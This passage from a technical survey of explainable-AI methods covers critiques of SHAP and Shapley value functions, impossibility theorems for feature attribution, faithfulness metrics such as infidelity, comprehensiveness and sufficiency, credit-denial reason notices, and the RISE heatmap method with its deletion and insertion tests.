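One defence of SHAP is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Relevance concerns which features are needed to guarantee the prediction, whereas Shapley values divide the difference between the prediction and the average score among the features. In the counterexample, that difference is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and Shapley's rule correctly assigns 0 to *x*<sub>1</sub> and 1/4 to *x*<sub>2</sub>. The defence works for a reader who wants that division. But a reader who sees these values under the heading "feature importance" will probably expect changing *x*<sub>2</sub> to affect the score more than changing *x*<sub>1</sub>, and the opposite is true.

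One limitation of relevance is that it is all or nothing. In the linear model *x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> + 3*x*<sub>3</sub>, changing any one feature changes the score, so only the set of all three is sufficient. The test therefore counts them as equally relevant, although *x*<sub>3</sub> has three times the coefficient of *x*<sub>1</sub>. For numerical outputs, *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) ignores changes in the score smaller than a tolerance δ, but the result may then depend on δ. Another limitation is that the test requires the prediction to hold for every possible input, so a single input that never occurs in practice can make a feature relevant.

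### Changing the value function

The critics have changed their diagnosis over time. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", though it already suspected that the calculation included sets of features it should not. By 2025, Marques-Silva and colleagues blamed only the value function. They keep the Shapley formula but replace the expected score with

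$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the counterexample, {*x*<sub>1</sub>} and the full set are worth 1, while {*x*<sub>2</sub>} and the empty set are worth 0, so the Shapley values become 1 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0 for *x*<sub>2</sub>. A feature's score is now the share of orders in which adding it makes the set sufficient. Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voting power the same way in 1954, by counting how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

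With this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, and renaming the classes doesn't change the scores. But the scores no longer depend on the size of a feature's effect. For the linear model above, with δ = 0, each feature scores 1/3, whereas the marginal SHAP values for inputs of 1 are 1, 2 and 3, which reflect the coefficients. The same equal split makes additivity seem necessary for linear models. The repair therefore suits a yes-or-no decision better than a risk score.

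Research on databases also weakens the idea that Shapley's axioms pick out one correct measure. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) study how much each fact in a database contributes to the answer to a query, a problem for which researchers already used a game with values of 0 and 1. When they translated Shapley's four axioms into this setting, they found only two clearly desirable and one nonsensical. They propose scoring a fact by the number and size of the minimal sets of facts that contain it, with weights that the user can choose. Every measure in this family is also the Shapley value of some game, so calling a score a Shapley value does little to justify it until someone has defended the choice of game. They also suggest a way to adapt their measures to SHAP, though this would take more computation.

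Computation time is a problem for any repair of this kind. A score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features also identifies the relevant ones, and Bienvenu and colleagues point out that deciding which features are relevant is already NP-hard. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proves that the repaired scores are NP-hard to compute for certain logical circuits, even though fast algorithms can compute the ordinary SHAP scores of those circuits exactly. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for models written out as complete tables, but a table for 30 yes-or-no features has more than a billion rows. In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues still described exact computation as an open research topic.

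Their software, nuSHAP, makes two approximations. It samples random orders of the features, and it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every sampled input that shares those feature values with the explained input also gets the same prediction. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took an average of 49 seconds per explanation, compared with 281 for SHAP. On the small iris dataset, nuSHAP was slower, taking 1.5 seconds, while SHAP's time rounded to zero. But a set may pass only because the sample lacks an input that would make it fail. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are accurate for the data but may not fully reflect the model.

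Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list. The average overlap was 0.84 for iris, 0.70 for mux6, 0.37 for adult and 0.0 for MNIST. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which is hard to reconcile with the results for iris and mux6. They also find it surprising that the overlap never reaches 1. But with their settings, the basic formula gives even identical lists only about 0.97 if it stops after five places, and 0.97 is the highest value they report. The experiment shows that the choice of value function often changes the ranking, but it can't show that SHAP's ranking is wrong, because it uses nuSHAP as the standard.

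### Acting on an attribution

Many people consult an attribution because they want to change an outcome. Kumar and colleagues show that it can mislead them even when the model has a single feature and no credit has to be divided among features. Their model is *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *x* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0, and a person with *x* = 1 gets the maximum score of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. Raising *x* to 2 would lower the score to 1, but the person might reasonably take the positive Shapley value to mean that a higher *x* would raise the score.

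The value of +2 explains why the output is 2 rather than the average. Kumar and colleagues note that the average may be an unhelpful comparison, since there may be no input with that output. They suggest that someone seeking a better outcome needs a comparison with a case that received it. Even then, the Shapley value averages many changes, and only one of them is the effect of replacing that feature in the person's actual record.

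Users also seem to misread SHAP values. Kumar and colleagues cite a study of data scientists in which many participants misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Another study found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. These results concern how people use SHAP rather than its mathematics, but they make it risky to rely on users to remember what the average contribution leaves out.

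### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that nobody can recognise bad cases like Kumar's curve from the attribution alone. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score and the model's average score over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one.

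The user in the theorem wants to know how the model's score behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. For example, the score might rise with the feature or fall. The user sees only the attribution and must decide between the two. Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by sensitivity and specificity, the rates of correct answers when each of the two possibilities is true, taking the worst case over all the models in question. They prove that

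$$\text{specificity}\;\le\;1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin gives 50% for both, which already reaches this limit.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline data must lie outside the interval of interest. Second, the class of possible models must include models that combine any local behaviour the user is asking about with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

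Like the two-feature counterexample, the proof relies on the fact that the model's behaviour far from the input affects the average. Suppose a model has one feature and scores 0 at the input, which is also 0. Its score rises as the feature increases near 0, but its scores far away are low enough to make the average −1. By completeness, the attribution is 0 − (−1) = 1. A second model can also score 0 at the input and average −1, but have a score that falls as the feature increases near 0. Its attribution is also 1. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a model can ignore all but one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any attribution is compatible with any local behaviour.

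The theorem implies that the attribution alone cannot guarantee better answers than guessing in two practical tasks. The first is algorithmic recourse, where someone wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result, such as loan approval. The second is detecting spurious features, where someone wants to know whether the model responds at all to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

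A worst-case theorem does not rule out that attributions usually work, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the models *ax*<sup>*n*</sup> − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a normal distribution. For an input of 1 and a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the model's slope at least a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 test inputs per network. They found the right answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. These results are more worrying for SHAP than the theorem is, because the networks were trained normally on real data. However, the image tests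 treated single pixels as features, and patches might give different results. The study's version of LIME also drew its samples close to the input, which the public software doesn't do by default for tables.

The theorems do not matter to someone who only wants to divide a score among features. Correlated features cause a separate problem for rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear.

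Questions about local behaviour also have reliable answers from other sources. For a linear model, the usual attribution methods recover the behaviour correctly. For a small enough change to a smooth model, the gradient shows whether the score is sensitive to a feature, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail even at this task. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs. If the score can change at most *L* times as fast as the feature, *n* random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

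$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n},$$

and they never raise a false alarm. With *L* = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the score, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and for a watermark of ten pixels Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90%. Their method assumes nothing else about the model, so a user who knows what the watermark looks like may need far fewer.

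## Explanation error: disagreement with what the model does

Running a model on altered inputs can test an explanation as well as answer questions about the model directly. Suppose an attribution assigns 0.3 to the word "excellent" in a review that a classifier labels positive. A natural reading is that removing the word would lower the score by 0.3. Anyone who can run the classifier can check this by deleting the word and comparing the scores.

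Explanation error is the gap between what an explanation implies the model will do on stated comparison inputs and what the model does. The usual reading of an attribution is that removing a set of features *R* lowers the score by the sum of their attributions. The error for that removal is then

$$e(R)=\sum_{i\in R}\phi_i-\bigl[v(D)-v(D\setminus R)\bigr].$$

The Shapley values for the sickness score are +1 for fever and +1 for cough, so on this reading removing the fever should lower the score by 1. Instead, the score rises by 3, from 2 to 5, so the error is 1 − (−3) = 4. Both Shapley values are exact, so none of this error comes from estimating them. Getting one number for the whole explanation requires choosing which removals to try and how to combine the errors.

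### Wrong predictions with faithful explanations

This definition doesn't use the true label, so an explanation of a wrong prediction can have low error. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to associate snow with wolves, and it mistook a husky on snow for a wolf. An explanation that highlights the snow is faithful, because the snow caused the mistake. One that highlights the dog's ears might look more sensible, but a developer who relied on it would try to fix the wrong problem.

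It is hard to tell from a heatmap alone whether the model or the explanation is wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph that a model labels "bird". If the heatmap highlights the background, the model may have relied on the background, or it may have relied on the bird and the explanation method failed. If the heatmap highlights the bird, the model and the explanation may both be sound, or the model may have relied on the background and a faulty explanation hides this. This last case is the most dangerous because nothing looks wrong. Removing the background and running the model again gives further evidence of whether the model relied on it.

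### How researchers measure the error

The weighted squared loss that LIME minimises measures explanation error. It is low when the surrogate closely reproduces the model's scores in the neighbourhood that the kernel defines. The loss can be misleadingly low if LIME computes it on the samples it used to fit the surrogate, especially when there are many features and few samples.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that compares changes in the score instead. They call it infidelity:

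$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here Φ is the explanation and *I* is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution that the evaluator chooses. The altered input is *x* − *I*. If each feature is coded as 1 when present and 0 when removed, *I*<sup>⊤</sup>Φ is the sum of the removed features' attributions, and infidelity is the average of *e*(*R*)<sup>2</sup>. Infidelity is low only if the attributions predict the size of each change in the model's output, so doubling all the numbers in a perfect explanation would increase it.

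LIME's loss and infidelity can give different errors for the same surrogate. LIME's equal-weight fit to the sickness score predicts 4 for the patient with both symptoms and 2 for a patient with neither, while the model gives 2 and 0. LIME's loss includes an error of 2 for each patient. Infidelity includes no error here, because the surrogate's and the model's scores both fall by 2 when the symptoms disappear.

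Some explanations only select features, without giving them numbers. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Its measures of faithfulness apply to a rationale *R*, the set of words that an explanation selects. If *m*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, then

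$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(R).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the selected words are removed, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected words remain, and lower is better.

A rationale can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a review contains "excellent" and "superb", and the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 if either word is present and 0.5 if both are missing. The rationale "excellent" is sufficient because it gives 0.9 on its own, but removing it also leaves the probability at 0.9, so its comprehensiveness is 0. If the classifier needed both words to reach 0.9, removing "excellent" would lower the probability by 0.4, and so would keeping it alone, so the rationale would be comprehensive but insufficient.

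DeYoung and colleagues grade numerical attributions by ranking the words by attribution, running the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and averaging the results. The table shows their results for a network that classifies film reviews. "Attention" uses the weights the network applies when combining its representations of the words, and "gradient" measures how sensitive the output is to each word.

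| Attribution | Agreement with human highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME agreed with the human highlights only slightly more than random numbers did, yet it had the best scores on both tests of faithfulness, which shows that a method can score well on faithfulness without producing plausible explanations. LIME also had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. However, the tests gave it an advantage over attention and gradients because they delete words, and LIME also chooses its weights by deleting words.

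The remaining approach uses a model whose important features are known and counts how many of them the explanation includes, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with their ten-word classifiers. This requires no assumption about what an attribution's size means, but it can't be used on the opaque models that most need explaining.

### The choice of comparisons on the sickness score

The sickness score has only three possible removals, so its infidelity is easy to calculate. The drops are −3 for removing either symptom and 2 for removing both. The table compares four attributions, with equal weight on the three removals:

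| Attribution (fever, cough) | Error, fever removed | Error, cough removed | Error, both removed | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 10.67 |
| (−3, −3) | 0 | 0 | −8 | 21.33 |
| (−1/3, −1/3) | 2.67 | 2.67 | −2.67 | 7.11 |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | −2 | 7.33 |

The pair −1/3 and −1/3 has the lowest error of any attribution here, yet it is still wrong by 2.67 points every time, on a score that runs from 0 to 5. Attributing zero to both symptoms does almost as well, and better than the exact Shapley values. A low infidelity therefore means little unless it is compared with the infidelity of an explanation that attributes zero to every feature.

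The ranking also depends on the weights. If the evaluator tries only single removals, −3 and −3 is exact. If the evaluator tries only the joint removal, +1 and +1 is exact, but so is any other pair that adds up to 2, such as +100 and −98. Between these extremes, let the joint removal have *w* times the weight of each single removal. The best attribution gives both symptoms

$$\frac{2w-3}{2w+1},$$

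which is negative when *w* is below 1.5 and positive above it. The evaluator's choice of *w* decides whether the best explanation counts a fever for or against sickness, although the model has not changed.

Yeh and colleagues prove general versions of these results. When the only comparison replaces the whole input with a baseline, any explanation whose attributions add up to the total change in the score is optimal. When the comparisons remove one feature at a time, the optimal explanation is the list of single-feature effects. When the comparisons are weighted by the Shapley kernel, it is the Shapley value. In the sickness example, this kernel puts infinite weight on the joint removal, and as *w* grows the formula approaches +1. Each of these methods is thus the most faithful for some choice of comparisons.

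In their experiments, too, the ranking of explanations depended on which removals were tested. They tested explanations of image classifiers by removing square patches, and included a new method designed to minimise infidelity for exactly those removals. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the new method had an infidelity of 2.27, compared with 5.78 for Kernel SHAP and 15.99 for plain gradients. When they sampled the removals from the Shapley kernel instead, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. These results show which explanation is better only if there is a reason to care more about one set of removals than the other.

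A small study suggests that an explanation can be more useful to people when its comparisons match the question they are asking. Yeh and colleagues made images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model that relied only on the picture and another that relied only on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations of both models and judged which half each model used. With an explanation that minimised infidelity for removing either half, 88% of their answers were right. With three gradient-based explanations, between 47% and 53% were right, which is about chance. But removing one half of the image directly tests which half a model uses, and each figure rests on only 32 answers, so the study provides little evidence about whether low infidelity helps people in general.

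### Measures that rank explanations in opposite orders

Infidelity and comprehensiveness are only two of many metrics for evaluating explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues identified 362 publications on ways to evaluate explanations without human subjects, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Some of these metrics measure properties other than faithfulness, such as how short an explanation is, how stable it is or how long it takes to compute.

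Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a common description of the measures that do concern faithfulness. Each one combines three choices:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega;s)\bigr].$$

The distribution ν determines the comparisons ω between the input *x* and altered inputs. The assessment rule ℓ turns the model scores *s* from each comparison into a judgement of the explanation *e*. The aggregation rule 𝒜 combines these judgements into one number, usually by averaging. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures in this form, including the insertion score from the RISE paper. Four of the others show how the choices vary:

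| Measure | Comparisons | A good result | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Altered inputs from a chosen distribution | The attribution predicts the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random feature sets of one size, replaced by baseline values | Sets with larger total attributions cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The selected features removed | The score drops a lot | Only one comparison |
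| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | The score stays high | Only one comparison |

Changing how the results are scored and combined can reverse a verdict even when the comparisons stay the same. For the three removals from the sickness score, one could replace squared error with the correlation between the predicted and actual drops. The Shapley values predict drops of 1, 1 and 2, and the actual drops are −3, −3 and 2, so the correlation is +1. The pair −1/3 and −1/3, which has the lowest possible infidelity, predicts drops of −1/3, −1/3 and −2/3, so its correlation is −1, the worst possible. However, correlation ignores size, so giving each symptom +100 would also produce a correlation of +1.

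Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the ranking produced by either of the others. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compute infidelity from these single removals, and the other two measures from each attribution's top two features:

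| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution comes out ahead on one measure. The attribution in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but with only its two highest-ranked features present, the model's score is just 1. Restoring a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model is not especially strange. This example proves that such reversals are possible, but it cannot show how often they occur with trained models.

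The conflict might arise because researchers define faithfulness differently, or because their measures are imperfect estimates of the same quantity. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead that researchers share an incomplete idea of faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is true, but a list of words or numbers does not specify what that claim is. The same highlighted words could mean "the prediction depends on these" or "these are enough for the prediction". Someone has to choose a meaning before testing the explanation, and the choice should depend on what the explanation is for.

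Jacovi and Goldberg had already sorted tests of faithfulness by their underlying assumptions, and argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree because perfect faithfulness may be an unrealistic standard. That advice is sensible, but measuring degrees of faithfulness requires a scale, and the four-feature example shows that reasonable scales can rank explanations differently. In a later paper (2021), they called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete", which Shanklin and colleagues cite as a close precedent.

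The case for a shared idea is weaker than it may appear. The common description covers only measures that use the model's scores to evaluate an explanation, so all eight measures were bound to treat scores as the right evidence. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject all eight. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that this view is possible and limit their conclusion to the kinds of measures they studied. Within those limits, their conclusion is persuasive, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency clearly test different claims.

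### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on credit decisions, where US law requires faithful explanations. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant all the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe factors the lender considered. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications.

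Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It divides the difference between their scores among the factors and names those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of reasons, this is the same as choosing the notice that maximizes a kind of faithfulness correlation whose comparisons follow the Shapley kernel. They then examine whether the purpose of the notices justifies those comparisons.

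They conclude that the reference profile should be close to the standard for approval, because an applicant wants to know why the lender refused the application rather than approving it. The official guidance gives a similar example, comparing the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. With that profile, a notice could list a factor on which the applicant already matches many people who got credit.

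It is harder to settle how to credit factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley value gives 2 to each interacting factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting the figure for credit use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

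Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the two notices differently here. Removing late payments and recent applications lowers the log odds by 5.5, while removing late payments and heavy credit use lowers them by 7, so the second pair is more comprehensive. If only the named factors differ from the reference profile, the first pair adds 5.5 and the second adds only 3, so the first pair, which the bank chose, is more sufficient.

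Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not always work. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat interactions, but they show that a lender would have to defend ranking reasons by their share of the total difference when applicants may care more about which correction would help most.

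### LIME and Kernel SHAP on tabular data

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME and Kernel SHAP on 32 datasets, training a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each. They also tested Feature Ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average, similar to the procedure that gives −3 and −3 for the sickness score.

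They used two measures of faithfulness. Faithfulness Estimate runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well attributions match the changes in the prediction when features are altered. Selectivity removes features in order of importance and tracks the model's output, much like the deletion test. They also measured average sensitivity, which is how much an explanation changes after a small change to the input. The table shows the range of averages across ten groups of models, sorted by predictive performance, for examples that all three models classified correctly:

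| Method | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature Ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.28 to 0.64 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

On Faithfulness Estimate, Kernel SHAP did better than LIME, and Feature Ablation did far better than both. On Selectivity, the methods scored almost the same, with averages differing by at most about 0.04 within any group. Pereira and colleagues suspect that Feature Ablation did so well on Faithfulness Estimate because the method and the measure alter features in a similar way. The attribution of −3 and −3 has the same advantage when features are only removed one at a time.

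LIME's poor results apply to a particular configuration, which used only 200 samples per explanation and a kernel width of 0.1 on datasets averaging about 93 features. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 samples in their test of faithfulness. Pereira and colleagues themselves attribute some of the instability in LIME's faithfulness to the kernel settings. LIME was still the method least affected by small changes to the input in most of the groups, though stability does not make up for low faithfulness.

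In every group of the benchmark, Kernel SHAP's average faithfulness on examples that all three models got wrong was within 0.07 of its average on examples they all got right. LIME's average was lower for wrong predictions in eight of the ten groups. So explanations of wrong predictions may sometimes be less faithful, but Kernel SHAP's results show that they don't have to be.

Other recent comparisons do not reproduce SHAP's lead. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports rank correlations for faithfulness of 0.71 for LIME and 0.63 for SHAP on housing data, and 0.31 and 0.29 on wine data. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) compared the methods on three artificial datasets. They tied at 0.79 on one, LIME led by 0.66 to 0.62 on another, and SHAP led by 0.86 to 0.79 on the third, with overlapping confidence intervals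 each time. Random attributions scored between 0.56 and 0.65 in the same tests, so a faithfulness score of 0.62 is within the range of random scores. These studies used different models, settings and measures, and they give no general reason to prefer either method.

### When explanations disagree

LIME and SHAP may give conflicting explanations for the same model and input. Krishna and colleagues documented such conflicts between explanation methods, which they call the disagreement problem, and Dembinsky and colleagues cite this finding. The conflict is a good reason not to rely on whichever explanation comes first, but it does not by itself show which one is wrong.

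The values of −3 and +1 for fever conflict only because they summarise different comparisons. In other cases, one method may have drawn too few samples, or both may be wrong. Averaging the two values does not resolve the conflict, because it gives −1 for each symptom, which does not predict the exact change in the model's output for any of the three removals.

Explanations that agree can be just as misleading. LIME with equal weights and SHAP both give +1 and +1, but the score rises by 3 when the fever goes away. A user can check the explanations by deciding which change matters, working out what each explanation implies about it, and running the model with that change.

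## RISE and the deletion and insertion tests

A heatmap of a typical photograph contains about 50,000 numbers, one for each pixel, which is too many to check one at a time. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced a method for computing heatmaps, RISE, and two tests for evaluating them. RISE computes a heatmap from the model's scores on thousands of partly hidden copies of the photograph. The deletion and insertion tests take a heatmap from RISE or any other method and change the photograph's pixels in order of their importance in the heatmap.

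### The RISE map

RISE defines a pixel's importance as the model's average score over the random masks that keep that pixel:

$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_M\bigl[f(I\odot M)\,\big|\,M(\lambda)=1\bigr].$$

Here *I* is the image, *f* gives the model's score for one class, and *M* is a random mask with a value for every pixel λ. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, which sets removed pixels to zero. If the model relies on a pixel, the score should be higher on average when the mask keeps that pixel.

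RISE does not need a separate set of masks for each pixel. The probability of drawing a particular mask *m*, given that the mask keeps λ, is

$$P[M=m\mid M(\lambda)=1]=\frac{m(\lambda)\,P[M=m]}{P[M(\lambda)=1]},$$

because *m*(λ) is 1 for masks that keep the pixel and 0 for all others. The denominator equals the average mask value at that pixel, E[*M*(λ)]. Substituting this into the definition gives

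$$S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_m f(I\odot m)\,m(\lambda)\,P[M=m].$$

There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws *N* at random and uses the estimate

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I\odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda).$$

The map is therefore a sum of the masks, each weighted by the model's score for the image with that mask applied. Every run of the model contributes to the estimate for every pixel, and RISE does not fit a surrogate model.

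The score can be any single number. For a photograph of two birds, ResNet50 gave "person" a probability of 39%, and the RISE map for "person" showed that most of the evidence came from the bird on the left. Petsiuk and colleagues also explained an image-captioning model, using the probability of one word given the words before it as the score. They made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the caption of a street scene, and one for "white", which was not in the caption.

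### Drawing the masks

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons not to draw a mask by tossing a coin for each pixel, which would be the simplest method. First, small changes to scattered pixels can alter a classifier's score drastically, as in adversarial attacks, so the scores might have little to do with the content of the picture. Second, an image of 224 by 224 pixels would have 2<sup>50,176</sup> possible masks, and a larger space of masks requires more samples for a good estimate.

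RISE therefore draws coarse masks and enlarges them:

1. Fill a 7 by 7 grid with ones and zeros, each with probability 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly from one cell to the next. Each cell is now 32 pixels wide.
3. Cut out an area of 224 by 224 pixels, starting at a random position up to 32 pixels from the top and left edges.

The smooth enlargement avoids sharp edges in the masked image and makes the final map smooth. It also gives the masks values between 0 and 1, so many pixels become darker without disappearing. A pixel at half brightness gets half the weight in the formula. The random shifts move the cell boundaries, so RISE does not always hide the same blocks of pixels together.

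A 7 by 7 grid still allows about 560 trillion patterns, so RISE uses only a sample of them. Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by experiment, using 4,000 for VGG16, an older image network, and 8,000 for ResNet50. They acknowledge that the limited sample sometimes leaves noise in the maps, especially when a picture contains objects of different sizes.

### RISE on three patches

A small example shows what the numbers in a RISE map mean. Suppose an image has three patches of equal size, A, B and C, and each mask keeps each patch with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The model scores the masked image 0.9 if A or B remains, 0.3 if only C remains, and 0 if all three are gone.

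Every mask that keeps A scores 0.9, so the importance of A is 0.9, and the same holds for B. Among the masks that keep C, three quarters also keep A or B and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.3:

$$S(C)=\tfrac34\cdot 0.9+\tfrac14\cdot 0.3=0.75.$$

C matters much less than A, even though its importance value is not far below A's. Suppose the image had a fourth patch with no effect on the model's output. Its importance would be the average score over all masks, about 0.71. The value for C is only 0.04 above this level, while A and B are 0.19 above it. Only the differences within a RISE map are meaningful, because even a pixel that has no effect can have a high value.

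When masks keep each patch independently with probability one half, a patch's RISE score minus the average score is exactly half its Banzhaf value, which gives every set of other patches the same weight. The Banzhaf values here are 0.375 for A and B and 0.075 for C. The Shapley values are 0.4 for A and B and 0.1 for C, so both rules give the same ranking as RISE. Removing one patch at a time would give zero for all three, because A and B can replace each other.

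The example also shows why RISE needs so many masks. With 1,000 masks, the difference of 0.04 between C and an ignored patch has a standard error of about 0.035, so noise could easily reverse their order. With 8,000, it falls to about 0.012.

Heatmap software often scales the colours to run from the map's lowest value to its highest. This hides the large constant, but it also makes a map whose values barely differ look as vivid as one with a clear peak.

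### Removing and restoring pixels in order

The deletion test uses the heatmap only to decide which pixels to remove first. Its inputs are the model, the image, the heatmap and a number *N* of pixels to change at each step:

1. Run the model on the intact image and record the score.
2. Set the *N* most important remaining pixels to zero.
3. Run the model on the result and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is zero.
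5. Plot the scores against the fraction of pixels removed, and return the area under the curve.

A good ranking should make the score fall quickly, so a lower deletion score is better. The insertion test works in the other direction:

1. Blur the whole image, run the model on it and record the score.
2. Replace the *N* most important remaining pixels with the originals.
3. Run the model on the result and record the score.
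4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the original image is complete.
5. Plot the scores against the fraction of pixels restored, and return the area under the curve.

In the insertion test, a higher score is better. The area under each curve is roughly the average probability as the pixels change, so it lies between 0 and 1. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing 224 pixels at a time takes 225 runs of the model per test.

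Samek and colleagues had already graded heatmaps this way with pixel-flipping, which alters parts of an image in order of attributed importance and tracks how the model's score changes.

Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image because restoring pixels to a blank canvas can create false evidence. If the restored region is oval, for example, the classifier may classify it as a balloon. Blurring removes most of the fine detail without putting sharp edges around the restored region. They add that all methods score higher with a blurred start, though higher scores alone are not a reason to trust the test.

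Blurring works less well for deletion. A good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and from the coarse colours that remain, so the score hardly falls. Setting the pixels to zero removes those colours but creates the sharp edges that the blurred canvas was meant to avoid, so the score may fall partly because of the black shapes.

Neither test involves human judgement, so neither penalises a heatmap for highlighting background that the model used, such as the grass around a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues also wanted to avoid the work of collecting human annotations.

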